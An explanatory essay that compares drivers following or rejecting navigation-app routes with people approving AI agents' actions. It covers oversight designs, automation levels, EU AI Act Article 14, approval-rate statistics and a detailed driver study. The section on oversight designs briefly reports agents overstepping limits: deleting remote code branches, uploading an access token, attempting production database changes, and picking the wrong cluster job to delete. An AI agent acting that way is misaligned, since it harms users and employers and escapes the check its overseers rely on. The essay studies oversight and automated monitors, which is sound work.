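# When people accept or override AI recommendations: what drivers' use of route advice shows about human oversight

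## How does a driver taking route advice differ from a person approving an AI's output?

A navigation app such as Google Maps or Waze proposes a route, and the driver follows it, ignores it or abandons it halfway. Such apps are recommenders, which are systems that propose a route, a decision or an action to a person. Researchers have recorded drivers accepting and rejecting these proposals and have asked them why. Human oversight of AI often puts a person in what looks like the same position. For example, a programmer decides whether to let a coding assistant run a command, and a loan officer reads a computed risk score and decides whether to lend. Lawmakers and AI companies count on that person to catch the system's mistakes.

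If the same factors lead drivers to reject routes and overseers to reject an AI's proposals, we can learn about oversight from the evidence on driving. How much we can learn depends on how similar the two jobs are, and they differ in some basic ways. A driver who takes route advice still drives the car, while an approver, a person whose job is only to accept or refuse what an AI proposes, leaves the AI to carry it out.

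### How a navigation app produces its advice

When a driver with Waze open crosses a stretch of road, the app records their speed as one data point for that stretch. A rolling average of these points, usually over five minutes, gives the current speed there, according to Waze's *Where do speed estimates come from?*. This average describes current traffic well but predicts the next hour poorly, so Waze blends it with speeds from past weeks, sorted by time of day and by weekday or weekend. Where it has no other data, it uses the speed limit. Drivers also report accidents and blocked roads, and Waze uses these reports when it picks routes for everyone else.

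Google Maps similarly uses a machine-learning model that combines past traffic patterns with live location data to forecast the traffic a driver will meet later in the trip. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a Californian freeway where cars typically do 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Past patterns can become outdated. When lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by up to half in early 2020, Google changed its models to favour the previous two to four weeks. Besides travel time, the recommended routes also depend on road surface, how large and direct a road is, and closures that local governments or other drivers report.

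The app uses these forecasts to pick a route, by default the fastest. If a driver has turned on the setting for fuel-efficient routes, Google Maps recommends the most efficient route whenever it arrives at roughly the same time as the fastest. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, point out that developers have assumed drivers want the fastest route, and that Waze immediately starts turn-by-turn guidance on the route it has chosen, so drivers have to look for alternatives themselves. Google Maps shows the alternatives as gray lines, and drivers can tap one before they tap Start. Drivers used to get little help in comparing the options. Since March 2026, first in the United States, Maps has also shown the tradeoffs, such as a longer trip for less traffic or a toll for a faster one, as Daniel (2026)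 announced in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*.

A deviation is any departure from the recommended route, whether the driver misses a turn or decides not to take it. The software treats both alike. Mapbox's navigation toolkit, which other developers build into their apps, automatically requests a new route as soon as it detects that the device has left the recommended one. Nobody asks the driver why, so researchers can't tell from a location track alone whether the deviation was deliberate.

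The route can also change while the driver is following it. Lau describes Maps moving a driver off a clear road because the model forecasts gridlock half an hour ahead. Android Central's *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* criticizes the app for making such a switch unless the driver cancels it quickly enough. A motorcyclist commenting on the article found this even worse, because a rider with gloves on, both hands on the handlebar and the phone in a pocket has to stop to dismiss the new route.

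### The main designs for human oversight

Most current arguments about oversight concern AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as files, email or a command line. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because it offers several kinds of oversight.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. Each request, called an approval prompt, covers one action, which the person allows or denies. The approver is there partly to stop overreach, which is when an agent's action goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a remote server after misinterpreting an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing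 cluster, and a third that attempted changes to a live production database. Nothing in these cases points to a hostile model, as each agent was trying to complete its task.

Asking a person to approve every action gives them the most chances to catch something like this, but it can also cause habituation, a decline in attention to a request they have seen many times. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, say that as agents run longer and more complex chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. Developers have therefore built systems that request approval less often or in a different way.

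With plan approval, a person reads the agent's whole plan and approves it once, and the agent then carries out the steps. This means far fewer prompts, but the person has to judge the steps before anyone knows what the agent will run into.

Standing rules move the decision earlier still. Claude Code automatically allows a fixed list of tools, such as those that read or search files, because they cannot change anything. Users can add rules that always allow a particular kind of command. How much control they give up depends on the rule's breadth, from little for running a code formatter to nearly all for running any Python script. In the product's "auto mode", Anthropic switches off rules as broad as the Python one, and a separate model reviews the riskier actions instead of the user. Human review resumes if that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

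A fourth design gives the person a limited time to veto an action that would otherwise go ahead. Automatic rerouting in Google Maps is an everyday example. The "watch mode" in OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator comes close to this design. According to Bengio and colleagues, the agent works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user actively supervises.

Finally, some AI systems only advise and take no action themselves. They give a score or recommendation to a doctor, a judge or a loan officer, who either accepts it or overrides it with their own decision. Of all the designs, this one most resembles route advice.

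Some approvers can edit an AI's output as well as accept or reject it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. A driver who follows most of a route but takes one shortcut is doing something like editing.

### Consent and veto

A scale from the 1970s helps to put these designs in order. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job of deciding. At level 10 the computer decides and acts, and also determines whether to tell anyone. The levels in between matter most for oversight:

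- Level 3: the computer suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
- Level 4: the computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
- Level 7: the computer does the whole job and tells the person afterwards.

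Route advice is at levels 3 and 4, as is the score shown to a loan officer. An approval prompt is at level 5, a veto is at level 6, and an action that runs under a standing rule is at level 7 or higher.

Levels 5 and 6 may give the same person the same information and the same two buttons, but they differ in what happens when that person doesn't respond. Level 5 requires consent, so an approver who steps away holds up the work, and people notice the delay and complain about it. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, so inattention shows up as harm, which people may not notice at all.

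An approver who clicks "allow" without reading consents in form only, and the agent then runs much as it would under a veto that nobody uses. Google Maps changes the displayed route at level 6, but the driving stays at level 4 because somebody still has to turn the wheel. A driver who misses the chance to cancel gets another at the next junction, whereas a person who fails to veto an agent's deletion of a file has no later chance to stop it.

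### The two roles side by side

| | Driver with a navigation app | Approver of an AI agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The driver | The agent |
| If the person does nothing | The car stays on its present road and the app recalculates | Under an approval prompt the agent waits; under a veto the action goes ahead |
| What the person can see | The road, the signs and the traffic, plus the map and the estimated arrival time | The proposed action and any explanation that comes with it, often without the files, accounts or people it will affect |
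| How soon they learn the result | During the trip or at its end | At once if a command fails; much later, or never, if it leaks a password |
| How often the system asks | Once at the start, then at turns and reroutes | Anywhere from once per plan to once per action |
| Who bears the cost of an error | Mostly the driver, in time and fuel | Often an employer, a customer or a stranger |

The most important difference may be what each person can see. Drivers have a lot of local context, meaning facts about the particular place or case that the recommender does not have. For example, they can see through the windscreen that a street is flooded. An approver has usually read far less of the relevant material than the agent, and may be looking at a single line of code, but can still know the decisive fact. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a user who knew which job they meant typed "cancel my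 job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

Drivers also learn faster than approvers, though they learn less than they may think. The Android Central writer set out on a 50-mile trip home that should have taken a little over an hour. After accepting a detour around an accident that had caused a fifteen-minute slowdown, the writer got home in two and a half hours, on roads full of other rerouted drivers. The writer estimates that staying on the original route would have saved an hour. That may well be right, but it is a guess, because a driver never sees how the other route would have gone. The lesson was still quick and painful, and most of the people the writer asked said they no longer let Maps reroute them. An approver seldom gets such immediate feedback. A bad approval may come to light weeks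 later, in another department, and a wrongly refused action leaves no result to learn from.

Drivers lose their own time whether they reject good advice or accept bad advice. For an approver, reading carefully takes immediate personal effort, while the harm from a bad approval often falls on somebody else. This difference probably also inclines approvers to say yes, even before they become habituated.

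A loan officer who sees a model's score is somewhere between the driver and the person approving an AI's output. Like the driver, the officer makes the final decision and may know things about the case that the model does not. But much of the harm from a mistake falls on the applicant, and the officer never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### What European law asks of the overseer

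Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the overseer's job for "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A consumer route app probably falls outside this category. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendments, a system that only assists users or adds convenience does not serve a safety function.

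The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* obliges developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be in a position to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
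- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, the fourth item protects the freedom a person has at levels 3 and 4, and the fifth is a veto. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under the law.

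None of this applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

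*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act's duty concerning automation bias. It argues that the Act places the burden on providers and does not deal adequately with a system's design and context of use as causes of over-reliance. The objection has force, because a person can know that people over-trust machines and still approve the two-hundredth prompt of the afternoon without checking it. Article 14 also ensures that overseers can reject outputs, but sets no figure for how many bad ones they should catch.

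### Two rates, and why 97% can mean anything

Measuring whether a person rejects the right recommendations takes two numbers, the share of good recommendations they accept and the share of bad ones they accept. Accepting bad recommendations is over-reliance, and rejecting good ones is under-reliance. Accepting some recommendations and rejecting others is selective reliance, which is well judged when the person accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones, so that the first share is close to 100% and the second is close to zero.

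People often report a single number instead, the overall approval rate. It depends on both rates and also on the base rate, the share of all proposals that are bad. Write *b* for the base rate, *g* for the acceptance of good proposals and *h* for the acceptance of bad ones. Then:

overall approval = (1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *h*

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 (2%) are bad, and two reviewers each reject 30. The first rejects at random, which stops 0.6 bad proposals on average and more often than not stops none. The second rejects all 20 bad proposals and 10 good ones. Both approve 97% of all proposals. The first approves good and bad proposals at that same rate on average, while the second approves 99% of the good ones (970 of 980) and none of the bad.

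The formula shows why the overall approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's judgement. With a base rate of 2%, a reviewer could go from catching every bad proposal to catching none, and the overall rate would rise by just two percentage points if *g* stayed the same. The rate is informative only at the extreme. A reviewer who approves 99% of these proposals has rejected ten, so at least ten of the twenty bad ones got through. Below 98%, the reviewer could have caught all of the bad ones or none. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of approval prompts, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they are exercising excellent judgement or none.

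Anthropic published both rates for the automated reviewer in auto mode. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from its own employees' work, so *g* is 99.6%. It let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, so *h* is 17%. Given the same 1,000 proposals, it would stop an average of between 16 and 17 of the 20 bad ones and approve about 98% of all proposals, a higher approval rate than either human in the example.

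The second rate is hard to measure because somebody has to know which proposals were bad. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore misses overreach that nobody noticed, so the true *h* could be higher.

Caution is easy to confuse with selectivity. The automated reviewer works in two stages, and Anthropic tells the quick first stage to err towards blocking. That stage lets through only 6.6% of the overreach but blocks 8.5% of the harmless actions. It is the more cautious of the two settings, but whether it is the better one depends on how much harm a missed deletion does compared with a needless interruption. Similarly, a person who becomes more suspicious of everything approves fewer proposals, both good and bad, and so may stop more bad ones without getting any better at telling them apart.

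### What it would take for a trigger to carry over

A trigger is a feature of the advice, the person or the situation that makes rejection more likely. Samson and Sumi recorded and interviewed 17 drivers, who left recommended routes because of triggers such as unfamiliar roads, missing local context and conflict with their own experience. Similar explanations from people who approve AI outputs would not be enough to show that the same triggers affect them.

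People's accounts of why they did something are evidence, but they come after the fact and can be wrong. A driver who missed a turn can easily remember having disliked the look of the road. An approver can say in an interview that unfamiliar code makes them careful, yet approve it as often as any other code. So before we treat unfamiliarity, or anything else, as a trigger for caution, we first need to show that it changes decisions. Ideally, an experimenter would show people comparable proposals with and without the trigger and compare how often they accept them. The proposals need to be comparable because triggers and bad advice may occur together. If an app's routes over small unfamiliar roads really are worse, drivers who reject them may be responding to the quality of the route rather than its unfamiliarity.

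The lesson from driving also applies to approvers only if unfamiliarity changes their acceptance in the same direction. Drivers who don't know a suggested road can stay on one they do know, so unfamiliarity can make them less likely to accept the advice. Approvers who don't understand a command have no familiar alternative, and might accept it because they think the agent probably knows best. In that case, unfamiliarity would still matter a good deal for oversight, but its effect would be the opposite of what driving suggests.

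Even a trigger that passes both tests may not improve oversight. For example, unfamiliar material might lower an approver's acceptance of good proposals from 98% to 90% and of bad ones from 60% to 52%. The trigger would have carried over, since it changed decisions in the same direction as on the road, but the gap between the two rates would still be 38 points. If 2% of proposals were bad, then for every thousand proposals the approver would stop one or two more bad ones and reject 78 more good ones.

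## Why do drivers follow or reject their navigation apps?

To find out why drivers leave recommended routes, Samson and Sumi filmed trips and then questioned the drivers about them. They recruited 17 participants by word of mouth and through social networks, leaving out people who drive for a living. All had been driving for at least a year and already used a navigation app or a system built into the car. Twelve drove in the Philippines, four in Japan, and one in both Canada and the United States. All but three were 30 or younger.

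### Matching each deviation to a reason

The researchers asked every driver to record at least one trip to work, one trip home and one trip to a place they rarely or never visited. Before setting out, drivers noted the purpose of the trip and whether it was urgent. A camera behind the mirror filmed the road and the people in the car and logged position and speed, while the phone recorded its screen. A data collector rode with three of the drivers, and the rest thought aloud as they drove.

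Drivers submitted 65 trips (31 commutes and 34 occasional trips), though many submitted fewer than the researchers had asked for. For each trip, the researchers traced by hand on a map the first route the app recommended and the route the driver took. They marked 153 deviations on 53 of the trips, and drivers followed the recommended route on the other 12. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers then showed each driver the film of the road alongside the screen recording, from ten seconds before a deviation to ten seconds after it, and asked why they had deviated.

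Samson and Sumi give the example of a driver who left the recommended route twice on one trip. At the start, he took a direct way to the main road because the recommended one looked needlessly roundabout. Later, at a fork on an expressway, he saw the app's warning of heavy traffic on his regular route but stayed on it because the recommended branch would have taken him farther from his destination. The two deviations would look alike on a location track, even though his reasons differed.

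The video must have helped drivers remember, but the reasons are still explanations they gave after the fact. Samson and Sumi developed their list of reasons from the first seven drivers and found few new ones in the other ten. Samson's doctoral dissertation, *Motivational Techniques that Aid Drivers to Choose Unselfish Routes* (2020), describes the study at greater length. Neither account mentions a second person independently sorting the same deviations, the usual check on this kind of judgement.

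### The choice before the trip

At the start of a trip, drivers chose the recommended route 37 times and their own regular route 28 times. The percentages that Samson and Sumi report for each kind of trip work out to these counts:

| | Recommended route | Regular route |
|---|---|---|
| To work | 6 | 12 |
| Home from work | 9 | 4 |
| Occasional trips | 22 | 12 |

Drivers mostly chose their own route to work and followed the app's route home, though with so few trips that difference could be chance. The 37 acceptances also overstate how often an app changed a driver's choice of route, because many drivers accepted recommendations that matched the route they would have taken anyway.

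Familiarity was a factor in the driver's choice on 56 of the 65 trips (86%), more than any other factor. It sometimes favoured the app's recommendation and sometimes counted against it. Drivers took their regular route on only 28 trips, so familiarity must have been a factor on at least 28 of the 37 trips where they accepted the recommendation. A fast arrival time, which the apps prioritise, was a factor on only 12 trips.

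Before a commute, drivers usually checked the arrival time and then looked for roads they knew. If the whole route was new to them, they searched the alternatives for their regular one and compared the times. A 29-year-old entrepreneur said he would take a new route if Google Maps showed that it was at least ten minutes faster, but he kept to the road he knew when the saving was two to five minutes. When he turns down a route that would save four minutes, he may believe the forecast and still prefer the familiar road.

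Some drivers had more or less decided against the advice before they saw it. A consultant tried not to follow the app when she could manage without it, because she felt "incapacitated" when it was unavailable. A self-employed man of 58 drove his regular route with Waze running, hoping it would learn his preference, but after some months it still did not put that route first. Samson and Sumi explain that such apps learn routes for everyone, not for a single user. A doctor ignored the directions on her way to work but kept Waze open for traffic updates. A count of people with an app running would include all three as users, although none of them was taking its advice.

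Drivers also had reasons that no routing software could have inferred. One wanted to pass a petrol station before a long trip, and another chose a route past a particular restaurant because the people in the car had not had lunch.

### Reasons for leaving the route

Once on the road, drivers avoided unfamiliar streets mainly on commutes, when the app offered a faster route and they were in no particular hurry. Avoidance also happened away from home. A student staying at a hotel drove to a museum along the road he had come in on the day before instead of taking the app's route. But a professor from Hakodate, in northern Japan, stayed on a stretch he had never driven because it seemed reasonable and saved him a U-turn.

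In other cases the app lacked local information. It directed drivers into gated communities with restricted access and down roads that were unexpectedly blocked, so they took another road and waited for it to reroute. The app also lacked some legal information. Cities in the Philippines bar certain vehicles from public roads at certain hours, and the rules differ between cities. The 58-year-old recalled riding with an Uber driver who hesitated to follow Waze into another city. The driver knew that such rules existed but was unsure whether they allowed the car there.

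Some drivers rejected recommended roads that felt unsafe. The professor refused a shortcut because it was narrow and he might meet someone on foot in the dark, though he thought it suitable for people who knew it well. Another student turned down a narrow back street because he was driving a rental car. All six women in the study, but only one of the eleven men, the professor, described leaving recommended roads because of poor street lighting. The app's travel times could have been correct in all these cases, but a shortcut that suits a local driver at noon may be a bad recommendation for a visitor at night.

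Drivers also left routes that made no sense to them. A software engineer's app proposed a way to work that was almost twice as long as his usual one and would take around 19 minutes. The app was apparently avoiding part of his usual route that showed red, for heavy traffic. He drove the usual route anyway, found the red stretch flowing freely and arrived in about 15 minutes. The researchers suspect that the app had mistaken cars waiting at a traffic light for congestion. The 58-year-old passed up a toll expressway for a smaller road beside it because it was before rush hour and there was no congestion to avoid. An IT consultant rejected a recommendation because it went too far out of the way, but his shorter route took longer because of traffic.

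Sometimes the traffic did not match the display. Waze directed a data scientist to leave the main road, take small residential streets and rejoin it farther on. He could see that the main road had cleared, so he stayed on it. The 58-year-old skipped a turn because the traffic on the next road looked just as bad as on his own.

The data scientist also rejected one road whenever Waze suggested it, because the app had sent him there many times and he had got stuck. He generally trusted the app and followed its recommendations, so his objection was specific to that road. The software engineer also drew on experience when he turned left early to avoid a junction with a traffic light he knew to be slow.

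### Missed turns and full car parks

Some drivers left the recommended route by mistake. When the app told the entrepreneur to turn right in 100 metres, he found four corners close together and missed the correct one. The consultant was supposed to drive straight across a junction, but she had no warning to leave the left lane, and concrete barriers and a line of trucks kept her in it. Samson and Sumi attribute such mistakes to late, missing, complex or vague instructions. They describe most deviations as deliberate but do not report how many were missed turns.

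Some other deviations were due to parking rather than disagreement with the route. On most of the trips with a single deviation, the driver had arrived, found the intended car park full and gone to look for another. Leaving a parking space at the start of a trip could also count as a deviation.

### What the percentages count

Samson and Sumi sort the reasons into four groups and give each a share of the 153 deviations:

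- previous experiences: 1.31%, or 2 deviations;
- situational awareness, which includes traffic that does not match the display, closed roads and full car parks: 33.99%, or 52;
- perceived driving suitability, meaning roads that feel unsafe or uncomfortable: 26.80%, or 41;
- practicality and sensibility: 94.12%, or 144.

The shares add up to more than 100% because drivers gave more than one reason for about half of the deviations. The first figure, 1.31% for "previous experiences", is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It amounts to two deviations, but Samson and Sumi discuss unfamiliar roads under that heading and elsewhere attribute 19 deviations (12.4%) to unfamiliarity. Either they counted unfamiliarity in a different group or one of the numbers is wrong. Samson repeats the 1.31% in the dissertation without explaining it.

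The 94% is also hard to interpret, because a driver might call the same route longer, winding and counter-intuitive, and it is unclear whether that counts once or three times. The figures for single reasons are easier to interpret. Drivers called the recommendation counter-intuitive in 57 deviations (37.3%), three times as often as they cited unfamiliarity. In the chart of reasons in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, the largest categories are likewise "farther", "counter-intuitive" and "circuity" (taking a roundabout way). So familiarity was the most common consideration before the trip, but on the road drivers more often objected that a route looked wrong. One likely reason is that people who dislike unfamiliar roads had already avoided them by choosing their regular route.

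However, the number of deviations is a poor measure of how many decisions drivers made. Drivers deviated on 53 trips, but only 37 trips began on the recommended route, so on at least 16 of the 53 the driver had chosen the regular route from the start. Each deviation on those trips may just repeat that first decision. The apps also treated drivers who ignored them as if they had missed a turn and repeatedly routed them back, which produced clusters of deviations in the same area. Two trips had 14 or 15 deviations each. Based on Samson and Sumi's totals, the eight trips with the most deviations must account for at least 48 of the 153. A few stubborn drivers could therefore have a large effect on every percentage.

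The study also has smaller errors. Its description of the method swaps the numbers of trips to work and trips home. The reported standard deviation (a measure of how widely the trips vary) for route deviations per trip home is 6.19, which is impossibly high. Those 13 trips had 30 deviations in total, and no trip in the study had more than 15. Even the most uneven split, 15 on each of two trips and none on the rest, gives only 5.6. The study is good evidence that drivers have these reasons, but much weaker evidence of how common each one is.

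### Unfamiliar roads and unfamiliar destinations

On a commute, an unfamiliar road was a reason for drivers to leave the recommended route, but most drivers going to a completely unknown destination followed the app all the way, even though every road was unfamiliar. Samson and Sumi attribute this to the drivers having no knowledge of their own to compare the route with, so they relied on it without questioning it.

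Drivers seem more likely to reject a suggested route when they know another way. A commuter who dislikes the look of a side street can stay on the usual road, but a driver in a strange town would have to choose another unfamiliar street.

The same person could behave in both ways on a single trip. The software engineer, the entrepreneur and the data scientist would run the app from the start without paying it much attention, then listen carefully when they reached a part they did not know. They relied on the app selectively, but based on their own knowledge of the route rather than the quality of the advice. On the unfamiliar parts, they were least able to notice if the app made a mistake.

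The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from the interviews, and the trip counts do not show it clearly. Occasional trips averaged 2.5 deviations, slightly more than trips to work (2.2) or home (2.3). But occasional trips included both places the driver had never been and places the driver seldom went. Drivers took a regular route on 12 of the 34 occasional trips, so they evidently knew the way. Samson and Sumi give no separate count for new destinations, and they acknowledge that holding the unknown destination constant would have produced clearer results.

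They see the preference for known roads as a case of the Einstellung effect, a bias towards what people already know. Some drivers did choose a familiar route that was longer and had a later arrival time, but that need not be a mistake. The entrepreneur compared the times and decided that a road he knew was worth a few extra minutes. A driver who never looked at the alternative would be a clearer example of the bias.

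### Urgency

When the software engineer and a nurse were late for something important, they took the fastest recommended route without considering whether they knew the roads. The engineer and the doctor also said that in a rush they checked only the arrival time. So time pressure could outweigh familiarity with the roads, the most common consideration in the study, at least when drivers were setting off.

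Urgency did not keep drivers on the route after they accepted it. Urgent trips to work averaged three deviations, the same as trips home to rest and trips for leisure. Other urgent trips, such as those to catch a flight, averaged eight, but there were only four of them, and they varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from almost none to 16. Drivers in a hurry may also have more reason to deviate, since every slow junction matters more. The interviews support the claim that urgency makes people accept a faster unfamiliar route, but they don't show that it makes people keep following the app's directions.

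### Following as a skill

The drivers who followed the app were often working hard. Brown and Laurier (2012), in *The normal natural troubles of driving with GPS*, made this argument earlier, using video recorded in people's cars. They identified five common sources of trouble: the destination, overly complex routes, superfluous instructions, errors in the map or the position, and badly timed instructions. Drivers need skill to work out what an instruction means on the road in front of them, and more detailed instructions can add to the confusion. The entrepreneur's four corners are an example, since he had accepted the advice and still could not carry it out.

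In an interview with VOA Learning English, Brown said that many GPS units have a small screen and give only the next turn, so drivers can't see enough of the route to notice that they are heading for the wrong place. A driver who accepts each turn has not necessarily judged the whole route. According to Samson and Sumi, Brown and Laurier required their participants to follow the GPS, so they could not observe how often people would reject a route if they were free to choose.

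Drivers can follow directions they don't trust. In Samson and Sumi's study, a pharmacy assistant's in-car system directed her away from her destination. She was visibly surprised but made the turn, having already asked a passenger to look for the next one, and the passenger switched to Waze. In a record of her turns, this one would appear as acceptance, even though she had stopped believing the system and complied only while she arranged a replacement.

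Experience with errors can make this kind of doubt permanent. *User experience with in-car GPS navigation systems* (Al Mahmud, Mubin and Shahid, 2009) compared young and elderly drivers and found that the younger ones had a more positive experience. Samson and Sumi report that the older drivers in that study had difficulty with in-car GPS and tended not to follow it completely, because they doubted its reliability and found that it gave too many instructions, while younger drivers were sometimes too dependent on it. The original is a two-page paper about 2009 devices, so it can't settle how older people treat today's apps. Still, distrust has not kept older drivers from using navigation. Scimex's *GPS technology is helping older adults to be more adventurous* reports a survey of 895 older drivers in the United Kingdom, more than 80% of whom used aids such as GPS. Among those who were poor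 at finding their way, users reported greater driving mobility than non-users.

The consultant's fear of becoming dependent may have been justified. In the same British research, people who used GPS more often relied less on landmarks to find their way, according to the University of Exeter's *How GPS helps older drivers stay on the roads*. This is only a correlation, and people who are bad with landmarks may use GPS more. The commuters in Samson and Sumi's study judged recommendations using their own knowledge of the roads. If heavy GPS use weakens that knowledge, drivers will have less basis for judging the app's recommendations.

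### Whether deviating cost time

Samson and Sumi compared each trip's travel time with the estimate for the recommended route. The 53 trips with deviations took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than estimated, with a standard deviation of 12.35 minutes. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of trips gives a standard error of about 1.7 minutes. The 95% interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, is about −0.3 to 6.5 minutes. The trips may therefore have been no slower than estimated, or more than six minutes slower. Even this range assumes that the 53 trips were independent, but only 17 people drove them.

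Eight of the 53 trips accounted for about 117 of the 165 extra minutes. These trips, which had five or more deviations, took an average of 14.63 minutes longer than estimated, while the 45 trips with up to four deviations took 1.07 minutes longer. Samson and Sumi conclude that travel time can get worse as deviations add up, but delays could also cause deviations. A driver who is caught in bad traffic or can't find parking will arrive late, and will probably deviate many times while trying to avoid the traffic or find a space.

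The bigger problem is that the app's estimate is a forecast, and nobody drove the recommended route at the same time to see how long it would have taken. If a jam had formed on it, a driver who arrived three minutes after the estimated time might still have saved ten. The 12 trips without deviations would have made a useful check. If they also ran three minutes over, the delay would more likely be due to low estimates than to the drivers' choices, but Samson and Sumi do not report how long those trips took. They also write that they computed the durations of both routes from the lines traced on the map, so the "actual" times may be partly estimates too.

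None of the drivers thought that deviating had made their trip longer. They were about right on the 25 trips with a single deviation, because the average difference from the estimate was about eight seconds. But the eight trips with the most deviations took almost 15 minutes longer than estimated.

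## Do other driving studies confirm those reasons, and is deviating wise?

The drivers Samson and Sumi interviewed said they preferred roads they knew, but interviews can't show how much knowing a city changes how people use an app's information. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz tested this in a driving simulator in the 1990s, varying both the accuracy of traffic reports and drivers' familiarity with the streets. They describe the experiment in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998).

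### Wrong traffic reports in Seattle and "New City"

The researchers recruited 24 men and 24 women aged 18 to 35, who had driven in Seattle for almost five years on average. Each sat in front of two screens. One played video of the road ahead, and the other showed a map on which the driver picked a route of seven stretches of road, one at a time. Before entering a stretch, drivers had to ask the system how heavy its traffic was, and they could ask about any other stretch for free.

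Each driver made two trips through Seattle and two through an invented "New City". The New City map was the Seattle network turned by 90 degrees, with video from elsewhere in the region, so the routing problem was the same in both cities but drivers knew only Seattle. On the first two trips, every report was correct. On the last two, one group received wrong reports for two of the seven stretches (71% accuracy) and the other group for four (43%). Some wrong reports omitted heavy traffic, and others showed traffic that wasn't there.

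Drivers started each trip with a $15 bonus. They lost up to $2.14 for each stretch that was not on the best route, and half of what remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. When all the reports were correct, they lost an average of $10.34 in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. Over the whole experiment, they asked for about as many reports in Seattle (32 per trip) as in New City (30), so they evidently had the information in Seattle but used it less well. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that drivers there relied more on their own beliefs about the traffic, or averaged those beliefs with the system's reports.

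This experiment supports the idea that people discount advice about places they know, because it gave the same people the same problem in a familiar and an unfamiliar setting. However, the system described the traffic without recommending a route, so the researchers inferred acceptance from how much money drivers lost. They also chose which stretches had heavy traffic, so a driver's memory of real Seattle jams was probably a poor guide, whereas relying on that memory might save time on real roads.

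Another result fits the interviews less well. Before each trip, drivers marked the route they would normally take, or in New City the one they thought they might take. If familiarity makes people stick to their usual route, they should have followed the marked route more closely in Seattle. On the first and last trips they did the opposite, following 48% of it in Seattle and 67% in New City. On the middle trips there was no difference. Each comparison is between different people, because half of the drivers began and ended in Seattle and the other half in New City. Still, the result suggests that drivers who know a city may improvise there as well as follow habit.

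After each stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100. Trust fell after wrong reports and recovered after correct ones, though less fully when errors were more frequent. False warnings lowered trust about as much as unreported jams, with average ratings of 71 and 69. Familiarity had no clear effect on trust in the system, but it raised drivers' confidence in themselves.

Kantowitz and colleagues conclude that drivers will tolerate 71% accuracy but not 43%, and they advise designers to aim above 71%. They tested nothing in between, so the lowest accuracy drivers will tolerate could be 70% or 45%. Continued use doesn't prove much either, since drivers had to request a report for every stretch they drove. Still, they made far more requests than the required seven, with 35 per trip when the reports were unreliable and 27 when they were correct. They seem to have responded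 to errors by checking more, although asking carried no penalty and a real driver has less time for it.

When the reports became inaccurate, losses rose less steeply in Seattle, the familiar city, than in New City, so the results don't support the researchers' claim that wrong information did more harm in the familiar city. The researchers attribute the smaller rise to a $13 cap on the loss from any one trip. Losses in Seattle were already close to that cap, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more damage the errors did there.

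Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results about familiarity. According to Kantowitz and colleagues, Bonsall and Parry found in 1991 that drivers accepted less advice as they learned an artificial road network. In the same year, Allen and colleagues used a real Californian network and found that familiarity had no effect on route choice, but they suspected that even their "familiar" drivers did not know the area well. With the Seattle experiment added, the evidence favours an effect, at least for people who already know the real streets.

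### What larger groups of drivers report

In 2026 the RAC, a British motoring organisation, surveyed 1,601 drivers about satellite navigation. According to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, 91% used it, though more than half of them did so only occasionally. Among users, 89% sometimes ignored the directions and 12% followed them without question. Over half complained that their device sometimes missed traffic jams ahead, and 44% complained that it sent them along small or narrow roads. Drivers in Samson and Sumi's study gave both problems as reasons for leaving a route.

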